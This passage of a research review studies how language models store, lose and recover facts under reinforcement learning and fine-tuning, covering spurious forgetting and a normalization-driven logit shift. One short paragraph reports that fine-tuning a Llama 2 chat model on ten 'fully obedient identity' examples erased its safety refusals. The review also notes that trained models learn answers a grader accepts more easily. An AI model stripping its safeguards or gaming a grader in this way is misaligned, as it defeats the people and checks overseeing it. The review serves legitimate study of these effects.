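A recovered answer therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to make the answer likely, but not that they contain that particular fact. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could train a second model on the same text with the fact removed. If reasoning produced the answer in that model too, the second model must have inferred or guessed it. Reasoning recovered 5% to 20% of the facts that the test classified as not encoded, which suggests that models do sometimes infer or guess answers, although the test may have missed some facts that were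 stored.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reasoning has to be repeated for every question, but further training might make stored facts permanently easier to reach. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answers and so teaches it new facts, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces itself. The most common version of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

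Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models this way to answer factual questions without reasoning. Training could still strengthen the facts it rewarded, so they removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | OLMo 2, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
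|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

The models improved on facts outside the training set, which suggests that they became better at recall in general. The gains depended on how often a model could already produce the right answer. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. When the model's usual answer was wrong but 9 to 16 samples were right, training corrected about 52% of the answers. When no sample was right, it corrected 6% to 13%. The trained model's advantage over the untrained one also narrowed considerably when both had 256 attempts, so training mostly raised the probability of answers that the models could already produce.

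Some of the improvement may come from how the models phrase their answers rather than from what they recall. To check the automatic grader, people judged 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, while the human judges accepted 56 and 64. The gain was therefore 14 answers according to the grader but only 8 according to the human judges. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests trained models also learn to give answers that are easier to mark as correct.

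Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a clearer example in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about trivia questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points. Its score rose by only 9.9 points under a rule that tolerated extra words. On Natural Questions, which was not used in training, the score under the more tolerant rule rose by 4.2 points. The model's reasoning did not look better, but it often reached the correct answer sooner.

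Scores on SimpleQA improved little or not at all. Ma and Hewitt's model rose from 1.8% to 3.3% by exact match, but its rise from 3.5% to 4.1% under the more tolerant rule was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement. One explanation is that models of this size have not stored most of those facts. This is more likely than Yang and colleagues' suggestion that their models gave too few correct answers for the training to reward, because models trained on easier question sets, where rewards were plentiful, did not improve on SimpleQA either.

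### Better recall or better guessing

Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude newly taught facts more strictly. They trained Qwen3 models on questions that the models got wrong and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text. The test questions were also ones that the models got wrong, but their subjects and answers often appeared together in that text, so the models had probably seen those facts in pretraining. The training and test questions used different relations, such as birthplace or occupation.

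Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1% in the 8-billion-weight model and to 7.05% in one with 30 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material raised accuracy to less than 1%. The starting score of 0% is partly due to selection, because a model that has failed a question three times may still get it right on the fourth attempt. The poor result for supervised fine-tuning suggests that selection accounts for little of the gain from reinforcement learning.

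Guessing is a more serious concern. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gives a correct answer, so these models must have correctly answered some questions about facts they had supposedly never seen. Either the text collection was a poor guide to what the models had seen, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is possible, or the models were guessing. Training that improved their guesses would also raise their test scores. Testing the models on rare facts left out of training could show whether they had become better at guessing or at recall, because only better guessing should help with those facts.

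The two studies also reach different conclusions about why reinforcement learning works. Yang and colleagues found that training only on the model's correct answers helped much less than also penalizing wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference (9.62% accuracy compared with 10.1%) when the model generated new answers for every batch. When they collected correct answers only once, at the start, accuracy reached 2.40%. Yang and colleagues collected new answers less often, which may explain the different results.

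### Learning false facts from rewarded reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, rewarding a correct answer also rewards the reasoning, including any false statements in it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied this in six models. They collected false statements from reasoning that ended in a correct answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. After training rewarded the reasoning, the models chose the false option 4.83 points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

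Models learned false statements almost equally well whether or not they had gone on to retract them, and became less likely to decline to answer questions about them. Because the test asked models to choose an option, it measured recognition and doesn't show how often they would volunteer a false statement, but the probability of generating one also rose. The same training can therefore make true facts easier to reach and add false ones to the weights. Rewarding direct answers, as Yang and colleagues did, should avoid this problem because there is no reasoning to reward.

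## When fine-tuning lowers factual recall, are the facts still there?

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose often lowers its factual accuracy elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions may get worse at trivia. Researchers can't tell from the lower score alone whether the trivia facts are gone, so they use other tests.

### Six tests for a missing fact

The table lists the main tests, and how each could succeed even if the fine-tuned weights no longer held the fact.

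| Test | What a success shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The fine-tuned weights can still produce the answer | A prompt that narrows down the answer, or many attempts |
| Answer options | The model can recognize the answer | Lucky guesses, or ruling out implausible options |
| Ranking by probability | The right answer is still a strong candidate | An answer that is likely for any question of that kind |
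| A probe on hidden states | The hidden states contain information about the answer | A probe that learned from its own training what right answers look like |
| Brief retraining on other old examples | The weights held the fact, and the model needed only to relearn the task | Examples that reveal the tested facts or make them easy to guess |
| Reversing part of the weight change | The reversed part was blocking the fact | Restored weights that put the fact back |

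Guessing can also make a real loss look smaller. If a model recognizes a share *r* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is

score = *r* + (1 − *r*) / 4

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that recognizes 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. If it then loses some facts and recognizes only 50%, its score will fall to 62.5%, which is a 7.5-point drop for a 10-point loss of knowledge.

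Reversing part of the weight change needs the most caution, because reversing all of it would restore every fact the original model had, even if the fine-tuned model had kept none. In the two-tower memory, for example, it would restore the Seattle term even if training had removed it completely. The test is therefore informative only if the reversed part is too simple to hold the recovered facts.

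A probe can also miss information that is in the weights. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small model, until it had memorized a chosen string, then applied a probe trained to detect text memorized in pretraining. The probe scored the string at exactly chance level (0.500) at six of the seven depths in the network, and at 0.521 at the other. It missed the string because it had learned to detect a different kind of memory.

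### A medical model that got worse at trivia

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions. Each training answer gave the correct option and an explanation. They then tested the models on unrelated questions, including some from TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, while MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, are multiple-choice. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning, leaving out MMLU's medical subjects.

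| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 65.03 → 43.95 | 32.96 → 23.27 | 30.57 → 1.04 |
| TriviaQA, partial credit | 71.04 → 56.59 | 43.06 → 31.41 | 39.10 → 13.58 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 64.82 → 65.51 | 73.26 → 73.75 | 66.74 → 67.45 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 44.17 → 42.65 | 64.75 → 49.03 | 58.74 → 45.89 |

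Llama's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell by 21 points, while its multiple-choice scores barely changed. Its partial-credit score, which counts the words an answer shares with the official one, fell by only 14 points, so some of the answers that no longer matched exactly must have been partly right.

MMLU and TriviaQA cover different facts, so this comparison doesn't show that the model could still recognize the facts it failed to recall. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the model a subset of TriviaQA questions in both open and multiple-choice form. The exact-match score on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The model also ranked the first token of the correct answer highest almost as often as before fine-tuning.

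That result points to expression failures. If the right first token is the model's top choice as often as before, and the model writes its top choice, it should start its answers correctly as often as before, so most of the lost points must come from what it writes next. This reasoning assumes that both tests used the same prompt, and it is weaker for answers that start with a common token such as "The".

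Chen and colleagues also examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong by exact match. In 232 of them (77.3%), the fine-tuned model's answer was in the wrong format or too long. Some of these answers started with the right answer and then added an unrequested explanation. The other 68 were wrong names, correct answers that the matching rule rejected, or refusals. A language model acting as a second judge agreed with 97.3% of these labels. When the researchers put four example questions and answers before each question, the fine-tuned model got 270 of the 300 right (90.0%).

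Chen and colleagues call all these cases "access failures", but the 232 format and length problems are expression failures. At most 68 of the newly wrong answers, or 23%, are access failures or lost facts. The four examples corrected 270 answers, at most 232 of which were format or length problems, so they must have corrected at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those 38 may be correct answers that the matching rule had rejected, so the number of facts that became retrievable again could be below 38.

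The 90% recovery rate is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased most of these facts, but weaker evidence that the model had trouble retrieving them. Few of the recoveries were probably lucky guesses, since trivia answers are hard to guess. Trying the same prompt on questions that the original model had also got wrong would give an estimate of how many were guesses.

### A changed guess about the task

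*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) offers an explanation for why a model needs four examples to give a short answer to a trivia question. A prompt rarely specifies what kind of text should follow, so the model has to infer the task. Fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer the tasks it was just trained on. In Chen and colleagues' summary of this account, the change suppresses abilities from pretraining that other prompts can still bring out.

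A simple calculation shows how much a changed guess could matter. Suppose a model treats a question either as a request for a short answer or as a request for an explained one, and exact match rejects every explained answer. Then

score = probability of inferring "short answer" × accuracy on short answers

If accuracy on short answers stays at 70% but the probability that the model infers it should give a short answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score falls from 63% to 42%, even though the model has lost no facts. These numbers are made up, but the drop is about the same as the one Chen and colleagues found on TriviaQA. Four examples of short answers would make the task clear and restore most of the score.

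This account fits the format and length problems well, but it is less clear why a model that has correctly inferred that it should answer briefly would name the wrong person.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retraining on some old facts could bring back others. It used invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, with five differently worded versions for each person. A model learned the biographies of 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about people in that group. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

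Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates, which seems too fast for the model to have lost so many separate facts. To check, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each with one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates recovered to nearly 100%. A copy from the end of training on the new people, which had answered only about 11% of the old questions correctly, recovered to 96%.

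The retraining could not have taught the model much about the people in the test half, because most attributes were chosen independently for each person. The exception was the city where a person worked, which depended on the employer, so a model that remembered the employer could learn the matching city from questions about other people. That could explain only one of the six attributes. This kind of training also does not produce a high score by itself, since Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on one biography per person still failed most questions after it.

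Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They define it by comparing three versions of a model: *M*₁ after learning the old task, *M*₂ after further training on the new one, and *M*₃ after retraining on material that shares no facts with the test. If *L* is the average error on the old task, forgetting is spurious when

*L*(*M*₂) is much larger than *L*(*M*₁), and *L*(*M*₃) = *L*(*M*₁)

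Strictly, a recovery to 96% doesn't quite meet this definition, since some of the errors remain.

The effect did not depend on unstable training at the start. Accuracy still collapsed at lower learning rates, but after 600 or 1,000 updates instead of about 200. The collapse also occurred when the new questions were about two attributes at once. But the model forgot little when each new task involved only 20 or 200 people, presumably because it could learn so few facts without changing much.

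Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to a loss of task alignment, their term for a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They compared the directions in which the weights moved at different stages of training. The first 150 updates from training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on questions had, and raised the error on the old questions. They infer that these updates were undoing the earlier training. Later updates moved the weights in different directions, especially in the lower layers.

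A changed guess about the task can't easily explain this collapse, because the model still answered questions about the new people, and those had the same form as the questions about the old people. Task alignment must therefore involve more than recognizing what a question asks for. Palit and colleagues suggest that it may partly consist of many old facts' hidden states shifting in the same direction.

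Zheng and colleagues' other main example concerns refusals rather than facts. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Further training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived than the biography results are, because the ten refusal examples directly teach the behavior that the test measures. A model without any safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

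### Learning to ignore a name

A model can also answer in the right format but get the fact wrong. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) explains how fine-tuning on true but little-known facts can cause this. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". Training on obscure people can teach the model to ignore the name, because it has stored so little about their names.

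Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model with one attention layer. The model divides its attention between the subject's name and the words that express the request. If *p* is the share that goes to the name, the score of a candidate answer is

score = *p* × (support from the name) + (1 − *p*) × (support from the request)

Given a name, an associative memory returns that name's support for the fact. Ghosal and colleagues call this support the fact's salience and show that it grows with the number of times the fact appears in the pretraining data.

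Suppose a model is asked for the occupation of a composer. The composer's name adds 2 to the score of "composer", the request for an occupation adds 1 to the score of "actor", and each contribution is multiplied by its share of the attention. If attention is evenly divided, "composer" scores 1 and "actor" 0.5. If the name gets only 30% of the attention, "composer" scores 0.6 and "actor" 0.7, so the model gives the wrong answer. For a more famous composer whose name adds 4, "composer" would still win by 1.2 to 0.7. The matrix that stores the facts is the same in all these cases, so the wrong answer is a failure to access the fact, and this kind of failure affects weakly stored facts first.

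Fine-tuning changes *p* by shifting attention toward whichever part of the question better predicts the training answer. That part is the name when the subject is well known, but it may be the request when the subject is obscure, because the request still points to common answers. The request is worded the same way for every subject, so each update on an obscure person also lowers the model's attention to everyone else's name.

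To test this in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues trained on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always the most common of each type (the USA, soccer and actor). One training set contained well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other obscure ones. None of the test questions had any of the three training answers, so a model that had learned only to repeat them would get every question wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones.

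The two training sets gave almost the same results for the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the gap grew as the test included less popular ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because recalling weakly stored facts requires more attention to the subject's name. In attention measurements, the Llama model also attended more to the name after training on well-known subjects. This fits the theory but doesn't show that reduced attention caused the errors. Restoring the attention and checking whether the answers come back would be a more direct test.

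The earlier paper *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a different problem, which it calls Frequency Shock. Fine-tuned models too often give rare answers that appear in the training set, and too seldom give common answers that the training set underrepresents. Frequency Shock can't explain the 7-point difference that Ghosal and colleagues found, because both of their training sets had the same three answers.

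Even fine-tuning on obscure subjects raised accuracy well above the 20.1% the model scored without fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that training on little-known facts raises accuracy less than training on well-known ones, but not that it makes the model's recall worse than before. Some of the improvement in both cases probably came from learning the answer format.

### Narrowing the gap with prompts alone

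If fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts mostly blocks access to other facts, a better prompt should recover some of them. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) tested this in *From Parameters to Prompts* by fine-tuning some models on facts they already knew and others on facts they did not. A fact counted as known if the original model produced it for at least one of several prompts. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared accuracy on plain questions with accuracy on questions that followed a few worked examples, most of which included a short chain of reasoning. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights when they stopped training early.

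| Question set | Prompt | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Plain | 28.25% | 40.30% | 12.05 points |
| EntityQuestions | With examples | 41.55% | 43.45% | 1.90 points |
| PopQA | Plain | 31.28% | 36.81% | 5.53 points |
| PopQA | With examples | 39.82% | 38.77% | −1.05 points |
| MMLU | Plain | 34.94% | 37.49% | 2.55 points |
| MMLU | With examples | 54.80% | 67.60% | 12.80 points |

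On EntityQuestions, the examples raised the accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts by 13 points and removed most of the gap. The examples came from the training data, not the test set, so they did not supply the answers. The model's weights must therefore have held enough information to answer many of the questions it had gotten wrong. On PopQA, a similar dataset, the gap reversed slightly.

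The choice of prompt exaggerates these results somewhat. Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. They used the same set for the other model, though a different set may have worked better for it. This tends to make the gap between the two models smaller, but it is unlikely to account for all ten points on EntityQuestions.

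On MMLU, the examples widened the gap instead. Gong and colleagues suggest that its varied and complex question formats may be responsible. In a test of written biographies, examples made almost no difference to either model. Rewording the EntityQuestions questions slightly, moderately or radically lowered accuracy, and the gap stayed large. Models trained on unknown facts therefore seem to need a demonstration of how to answer rather than a reworded question.

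The harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts also depends on how closely the test resembles the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on known facts from EntityQuestions and models fine-tuned on unknown ones differed by 9 points on other questions from the same collection, but by less than 1 point on MMLU (67.05% vs. 66.11%). If training on unknown facts had erased old ones indiscriminately, we would expect a larger difference on MMLU, although multiple-choice questions can hide some losses.

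In another experiment, Gong and colleagues took questions about facts already stored in a 70-billion-weight Llama model and disguised them by inserting stray characters into the names. A model fine-tuned and tested on the disguised questions scored 44.73%. When prompted to remove the characters and think step by step, the same model scored 84.08%, about the same as a model trained and tested on the normal questions without that prompt (83.11%). Fine-tuning had left most of these facts in place, but the disguise may have caused many of the initial errors.

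### Reversing part of the weight change

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) restored some fine-tuned weights to their original values, which prompting cannot do. They fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on questions about places, using only questions that the original model had never answered correctly. Accuracy on a separate set of questions about places was 55.33% after fine-tuning on 240 examples, but only 44.96% after 1,920.

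Ye and colleagues then took the model trained on 1,920 examples and reset the weights that had changed most to their original values. Resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy to 54.81%, and resetting 40% raised it to 55.44%. But the top 20% accounted for about 92% of the total change, so resetting them returned the model most of the way to its original state. The recovery shows that the later training hurt accuracy more than it helped, but not that the fine-tuned weights still held the recovered facts.

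Resetting 60% of the weights lowered accuracy to 1.48%. A model with that many weights reset also scored zero on math and summarization tests, so the mixture of old and new weights had apparently stopped working altogether. We therefore can't use a low score after such a reset to infer which facts the model had stored.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, on new facts about either invented people or real products. In both cases, the model then recalled fewer of the facts it had known before. They split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into separate directions and subtracted only the largest. This restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference.

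Subtracting one direction from a matrix shifts its output along the same line for every fact, by varying amounts. That can't restore a separate answer for each of many facts, so most of the recovered facts must have survived in the rest of the weights. The subtraction also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the corrected version recalled more old facts than the uncorrected version did at the same accuracy on new ones, so the correction did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

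### Facts that the tests did not recover

Each of these methods left some errors. The four-example prompt failed on 30 of the 300 trivia questions, which accounts for about 2 of the 21 points that Llama lost on TriviaQA. Some of those facts may be gone, but another prompt might recover more of them.

The two Qwen models also lost 13 to 16 points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, which is an exception to the pattern of stable recognition. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the models lost facts. The wrong options on TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so a model that still holds the right answer could score lower because fine-tuning made it more inclined to choose a familiar misconception.

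The remaining 4% in the biography experiment is better evidence of loss. Zheng and colleagues used the same retraining each time, and recovery fell from nearly 100% to 96% as the model learned about new people. In OLMo 2, Palit and colleagues found that subtracting the largest direction removed the sudden drop in recall, but not the slower decline that followed when the new facts were about invented people. A different correction might reverse that decline. Kaplan and colleagues measure forgetting as lower accuracy on well-known facts left out of the training, which doesn't distinguish the slow decline from the sudden drop.

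In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed a model long enough to see hidden knowledge start to disappear. In one version of their artificial grammar, every symbol could be written in six interchangeable ways, and they fine-tuned the model on text that used only three of them. The model soon went from using the other three half the time to almost never using them. But when one of these dropped forms appeared in its input, the model's hidden state was nearly the same as for one of the three kept forms, and the model could still use the dropped form to predict what came next.

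Both abilities began to fail at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more training than the model had needed to stop using the dropped forms. The model had passed both tests earlier, so the tests could detect what it knew, and failing both is stronger evidence of real loss than a wrong answer or a single failed prompt. The experiment concerned grammar rules rather than facts, but Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on only one.

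## How can learning new facts hide old ones and then bring them back?

Testing a model only before and after fine-tuning can show how much recall it lost, but not whether it lost more along the way and then recovered some. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues measured recall throughout fine-tuning in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people.

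Recall of the old facts collapsed within the first few hundred updates, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new people. The collapse was worse when the data included more new people, and it did not happen when the fine-tuning data covered people the model already knew. Mixing old biographies into the new data restored part of the lost recall.

Zucchet and colleagues described much of the old knowledge as "erased". The model's attention patterns barely changed, which suggested that it still attended to the right words, and a tiny associative memory with no attention also reproduced the collapse. They concluded that new key-value pairs corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers.

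This evidence suggests where the problem is, but it doesn't show whether the old facts were gone, because a change in the feed-forward layers could also hide them. The model still recalled some old facts after the collapse. In a few runs, its recall of old facts even improved after the initial drop, although it had not seen them again. Zucchet and colleagues called this "intriguing" and did not explain it.

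### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues designed an experiment to explain this kind of recovery. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each of six attributes, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves. They used one half for group A and the other for group B, so nobody in A shared a birthplace with anybody in B.

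They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from group B's half, recall of B changed little at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12% before the model had learned half of the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the rest, before beginning to erode slowly.

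An earlier paper, *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), also reports recovery without retraining on the forgotten text. It fine-tuned models on the same documents repeatedly in a fixed order, and they got better at predicting a document shortly before it appeared again. The effect disappeared when the order was shuffled, so it depended on the repeating sequence. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the old biographies never reappeared, so the recovery needs another explanation.

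### The conditions for a collapse that reverses

To find that explanation, they built the simplest network that behaves the same way, an associative memory with two weight matrices. The first matrix turns a key *k* into a hidden state, *h* = *W*₁*k*. A normalization step then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second matrix turns the result into logits. Transformers contain many normalization steps, including one just before the logits in the models that Palit and colleagues trained.

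The three phases appeared only under three conditions:

- The keys of different facts have a part in common.
- The answers to the new facts are concentrated in one region of the vocabulary.
- The network normalizes its hidden states.

When the keys had less in common, or when new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts declined gradually. Without normalization, it collapsed and never recovered.

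The common part of the keys is written as

*k* = √α *μ* + √(1 − α) *e*

Here *μ* is a vector that every key contains, *e* is a random vector specific to one fact, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how similar the keys are. Keys in a language model should share a common part because requests for the same attribute are similar. For example, "The hometown of Anya Forger is" and "The hometown of Curtis Emley is" differ only in the name.

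### How one update moves every old fact

Suppose the network is training on *n* new facts. For a new fact *b*, let δ_b be the direction in which a small movement of its hidden state would increase the error most. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so an update with step size η changes the first matrix by

change in *W*₁ = −(η/*n*) Σ δ_b *k*_bᵀ

An old fact *a* is not in the training data, but its hidden state is *W*₁*k*_a, so it moves whenever *W*₁ changes:

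change in *h*_a = −(η/*n*) Σ (*k*_b · *k*_a) δ_b

Each new fact therefore pushes the old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so the parts specific to each fact contribute almost nothing to this overlap. What remains is the common part, which contributes α. Replacing every overlap with α gives

change in *h*_a ≈ −ηα × (average of δ_b over the new facts)

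The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move the same distance in the same direction, which is the common shift.

The shift hides group A because every correct new answer is in group B's half of the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, the network's predictions for unfamiliar keys are spread over both halves, so all the new facts push toward group B's half. Their pushes toward particular answers within that half differ and largely cancel. When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together nearly as far, but the push toward either half was about ten times smaller.

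This also explains why recall of old facts collapses before the network has learned the new ones. The error on a single new fact affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/*n*, while the component the errors share affects every hidden state with a weight of α. In the simulations, which used 128 new facts, these weights were about 0.008 and 0.5. The network can therefore learn which half the new answers are in long before it learns each person's answer.

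### An example with logits

Suppose the model is asked for the hometown of someone in group A. The right city has a logit of 5, the next-highest candidate in group A's half has 2, and the highest candidate in group B's half has 3. If these were the only candidates, the model would give the right city a probability of 84%.

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds 4 to the logit of every city in group B's half. The candidate from that half rises to 7 and becomes the top answer, and the probability of the right city falls to 12%. But the right city's logit is still 5 and that of its rival in the same half is still 2, so the right city remains about 20 times as probable as that rival. Subtracting 4 from the logits of the cities in group B's half restores the original logits and the right answer.

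The same shift does little harm to group B. For someone whose right answer is in that half, the answer and its closest alternatives all rise by about 4, so their order rarely changes.

Removing the common shift does not undo changes specific to one fact. If training lowered the right city's own logit from 5 to 1, both rivals would still beat it after the shift was removed. These changes come from the small overlaps that the approximation left out. Each old hidden state drifts toward the answers of the new facts whose keys are most like its own. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact. Kaplan and colleagues derive a similar distinction between a bias that fades as a model learns new facts and lasting interference between facts with similar subjects.

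### Why normalization reverses the shift

Normalization keeps every hidden state at the same length, so as the common part grows, the part that identifies a particular fact shrinks. If the common part grows from nothing to the same length as the individual part, normalization shrinks the individual part to 71% of its former length.

Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as models learn facts about some people, they become overconfident about people they have never seen. The individual parts of the new hidden states therefore point toward wrong answers, so shrinking them at first reduces the error on the new facts.

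Once the network has learned the new facts, the individual parts of their hidden states point toward the right answers. The common part now weakens those answers, so further training on the new facts reduces it. The hidden states for the old facts contain the same common part, so their individual parts grow back too.

Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for the size of the common shift, *s*:

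rate of change of *s* = α√*d* × σ(σ*g* − *sm*) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

In this equation, *d* is the number of entries in a hidden state, and σ is the size of its individual part. The shared margin, *g*, is how much the common direction favors the right answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. The individual margin, *m*, is the same average for the individual parts.

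Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σ*g* − *sm* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. When fine-tuning starts, *s* is zero and *g* is positive, because moving toward group B's half makes the right answers more likely. The shift therefore begins to grow. Soon the predictions are all in the correct half and *g* falls to nearly zero. Whether the shift grows or shrinks then depends on *m*. While the network is confidently wrong about the new facts, *m* is negative and the shift keeps growing. Once the network has learned them, *m* becomes positive and the shift shrinks.

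Without normalization, the rate of change is α*g*. The shift stops growing when *g* reaches zero, but the equation has no term that can shrink it.

The equation assumes that *s* and σ are the same for all the new facts. Palit and colleagues also tested a version without this assumption, using margins measured during training, and it predicted the size of the shift to within 1% of its range. This strongly supports the explanation for the simple network, but it doesn't show that larger models behave the same way.

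### Subtracting the shift in small transformers

If the transformer behaves like the simple network, subtracting the common shift should bring back the old facts. To test this, Palit and colleagues calculated how much each logit had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged these changes over everyone in group A for each attribute, and subtracted the averages. The collapse disappeared, and the model recalled almost all of the old facts throughout fine-tuning, though recall declined slowly.

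The subtraction used the same set of averages per attribute for all 2,000 people, so it could not have supplied their individual answers. Even without the subtraction, at the lowest point of the collapse, the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of group A's facts.

Unlike most transformers, the first one had no feed-forward layers. In a version with them, recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. At the lowest point, subtracting the shift raised recall to 99%.

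Changes specific to each fact also contribute to the collapse, along with the common shift. When the researchers kept the shift and removed these changes, the collapse was shallower than in the trained model. In the hometown example, suppose the shift adds only 1.5 to the rival in group B's half, bringing it to 4.5, and a separate change lowers the right city from 5 to 4. Either change alone would leave the answer right, but together they make it wrong. Removing the shift restores the right answer, by 4 to 3.

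Palit and colleagues also restored one type of weight at a time to its original values to find which weights carry the shift. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, the weights that determine what information attention passes on accounted for 84% of the shift. In the other transformer, those weights and the feed-forward layers each accounted for nearly half. The weights that determine where attention goes accounted for only 11% in the first transformer and 3% in the second. This agrees with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues saw, although in Palit and colleagues' experiment the facts had survived.

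If recovery depends on learning the new facts, its timing should depend on how quickly the model learns them. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between 34 and 100 updates into fine-tuning, but always when the model had learned 36% to 44% of the new facts. That range is not a general threshold, since with 125 new people instead of 500, recovery began only after the model had learned 89% of their facts. The simple network behaved similarly, and its shift always peaked when *m* became positive.

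The mechanism also suggests why mixing in old biographies helps. In the simple network, repeating 16 of the 128 facts in group A during fine-tuning raised the low point in recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%. To keep the repeated facts correct, training has to counteract the common shift, which helps every old fact. Final recall of the other 112 rose only from 54% to 62%, because repeating some facts does little to stop the erosion of others.

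### Removing one direction from OLMo 2

Removing one direction from the changes that fine-tuning made to OLMo 2's weights restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling. Palit and colleagues used this correction to test whether the common shift also hides facts in a model pretrained on real text. The 422 old facts came from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues made for testing edits to facts, and the model mostly recalled them before fine-tuning. In separate runs, the new facts were about either invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, or real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

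Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% before it collapsed. The fine-tuning documents always put an answer directly after the words that introduce it, so the model became more likely to give an answer instead of continuing the sentence some other way. For every fact it gained this way, the right answer already ranked first among the possible answers.

In this model, the old facts appear in many sentences, so there is no single set of logits to average. The researchers instead corrected 112 weight matrices, because the largest direction of the weight change contains the common shift in the simple network. The table shows recall after 80 and 400 updates with the smaller set of invented people.

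| New facts | Updates | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, largest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
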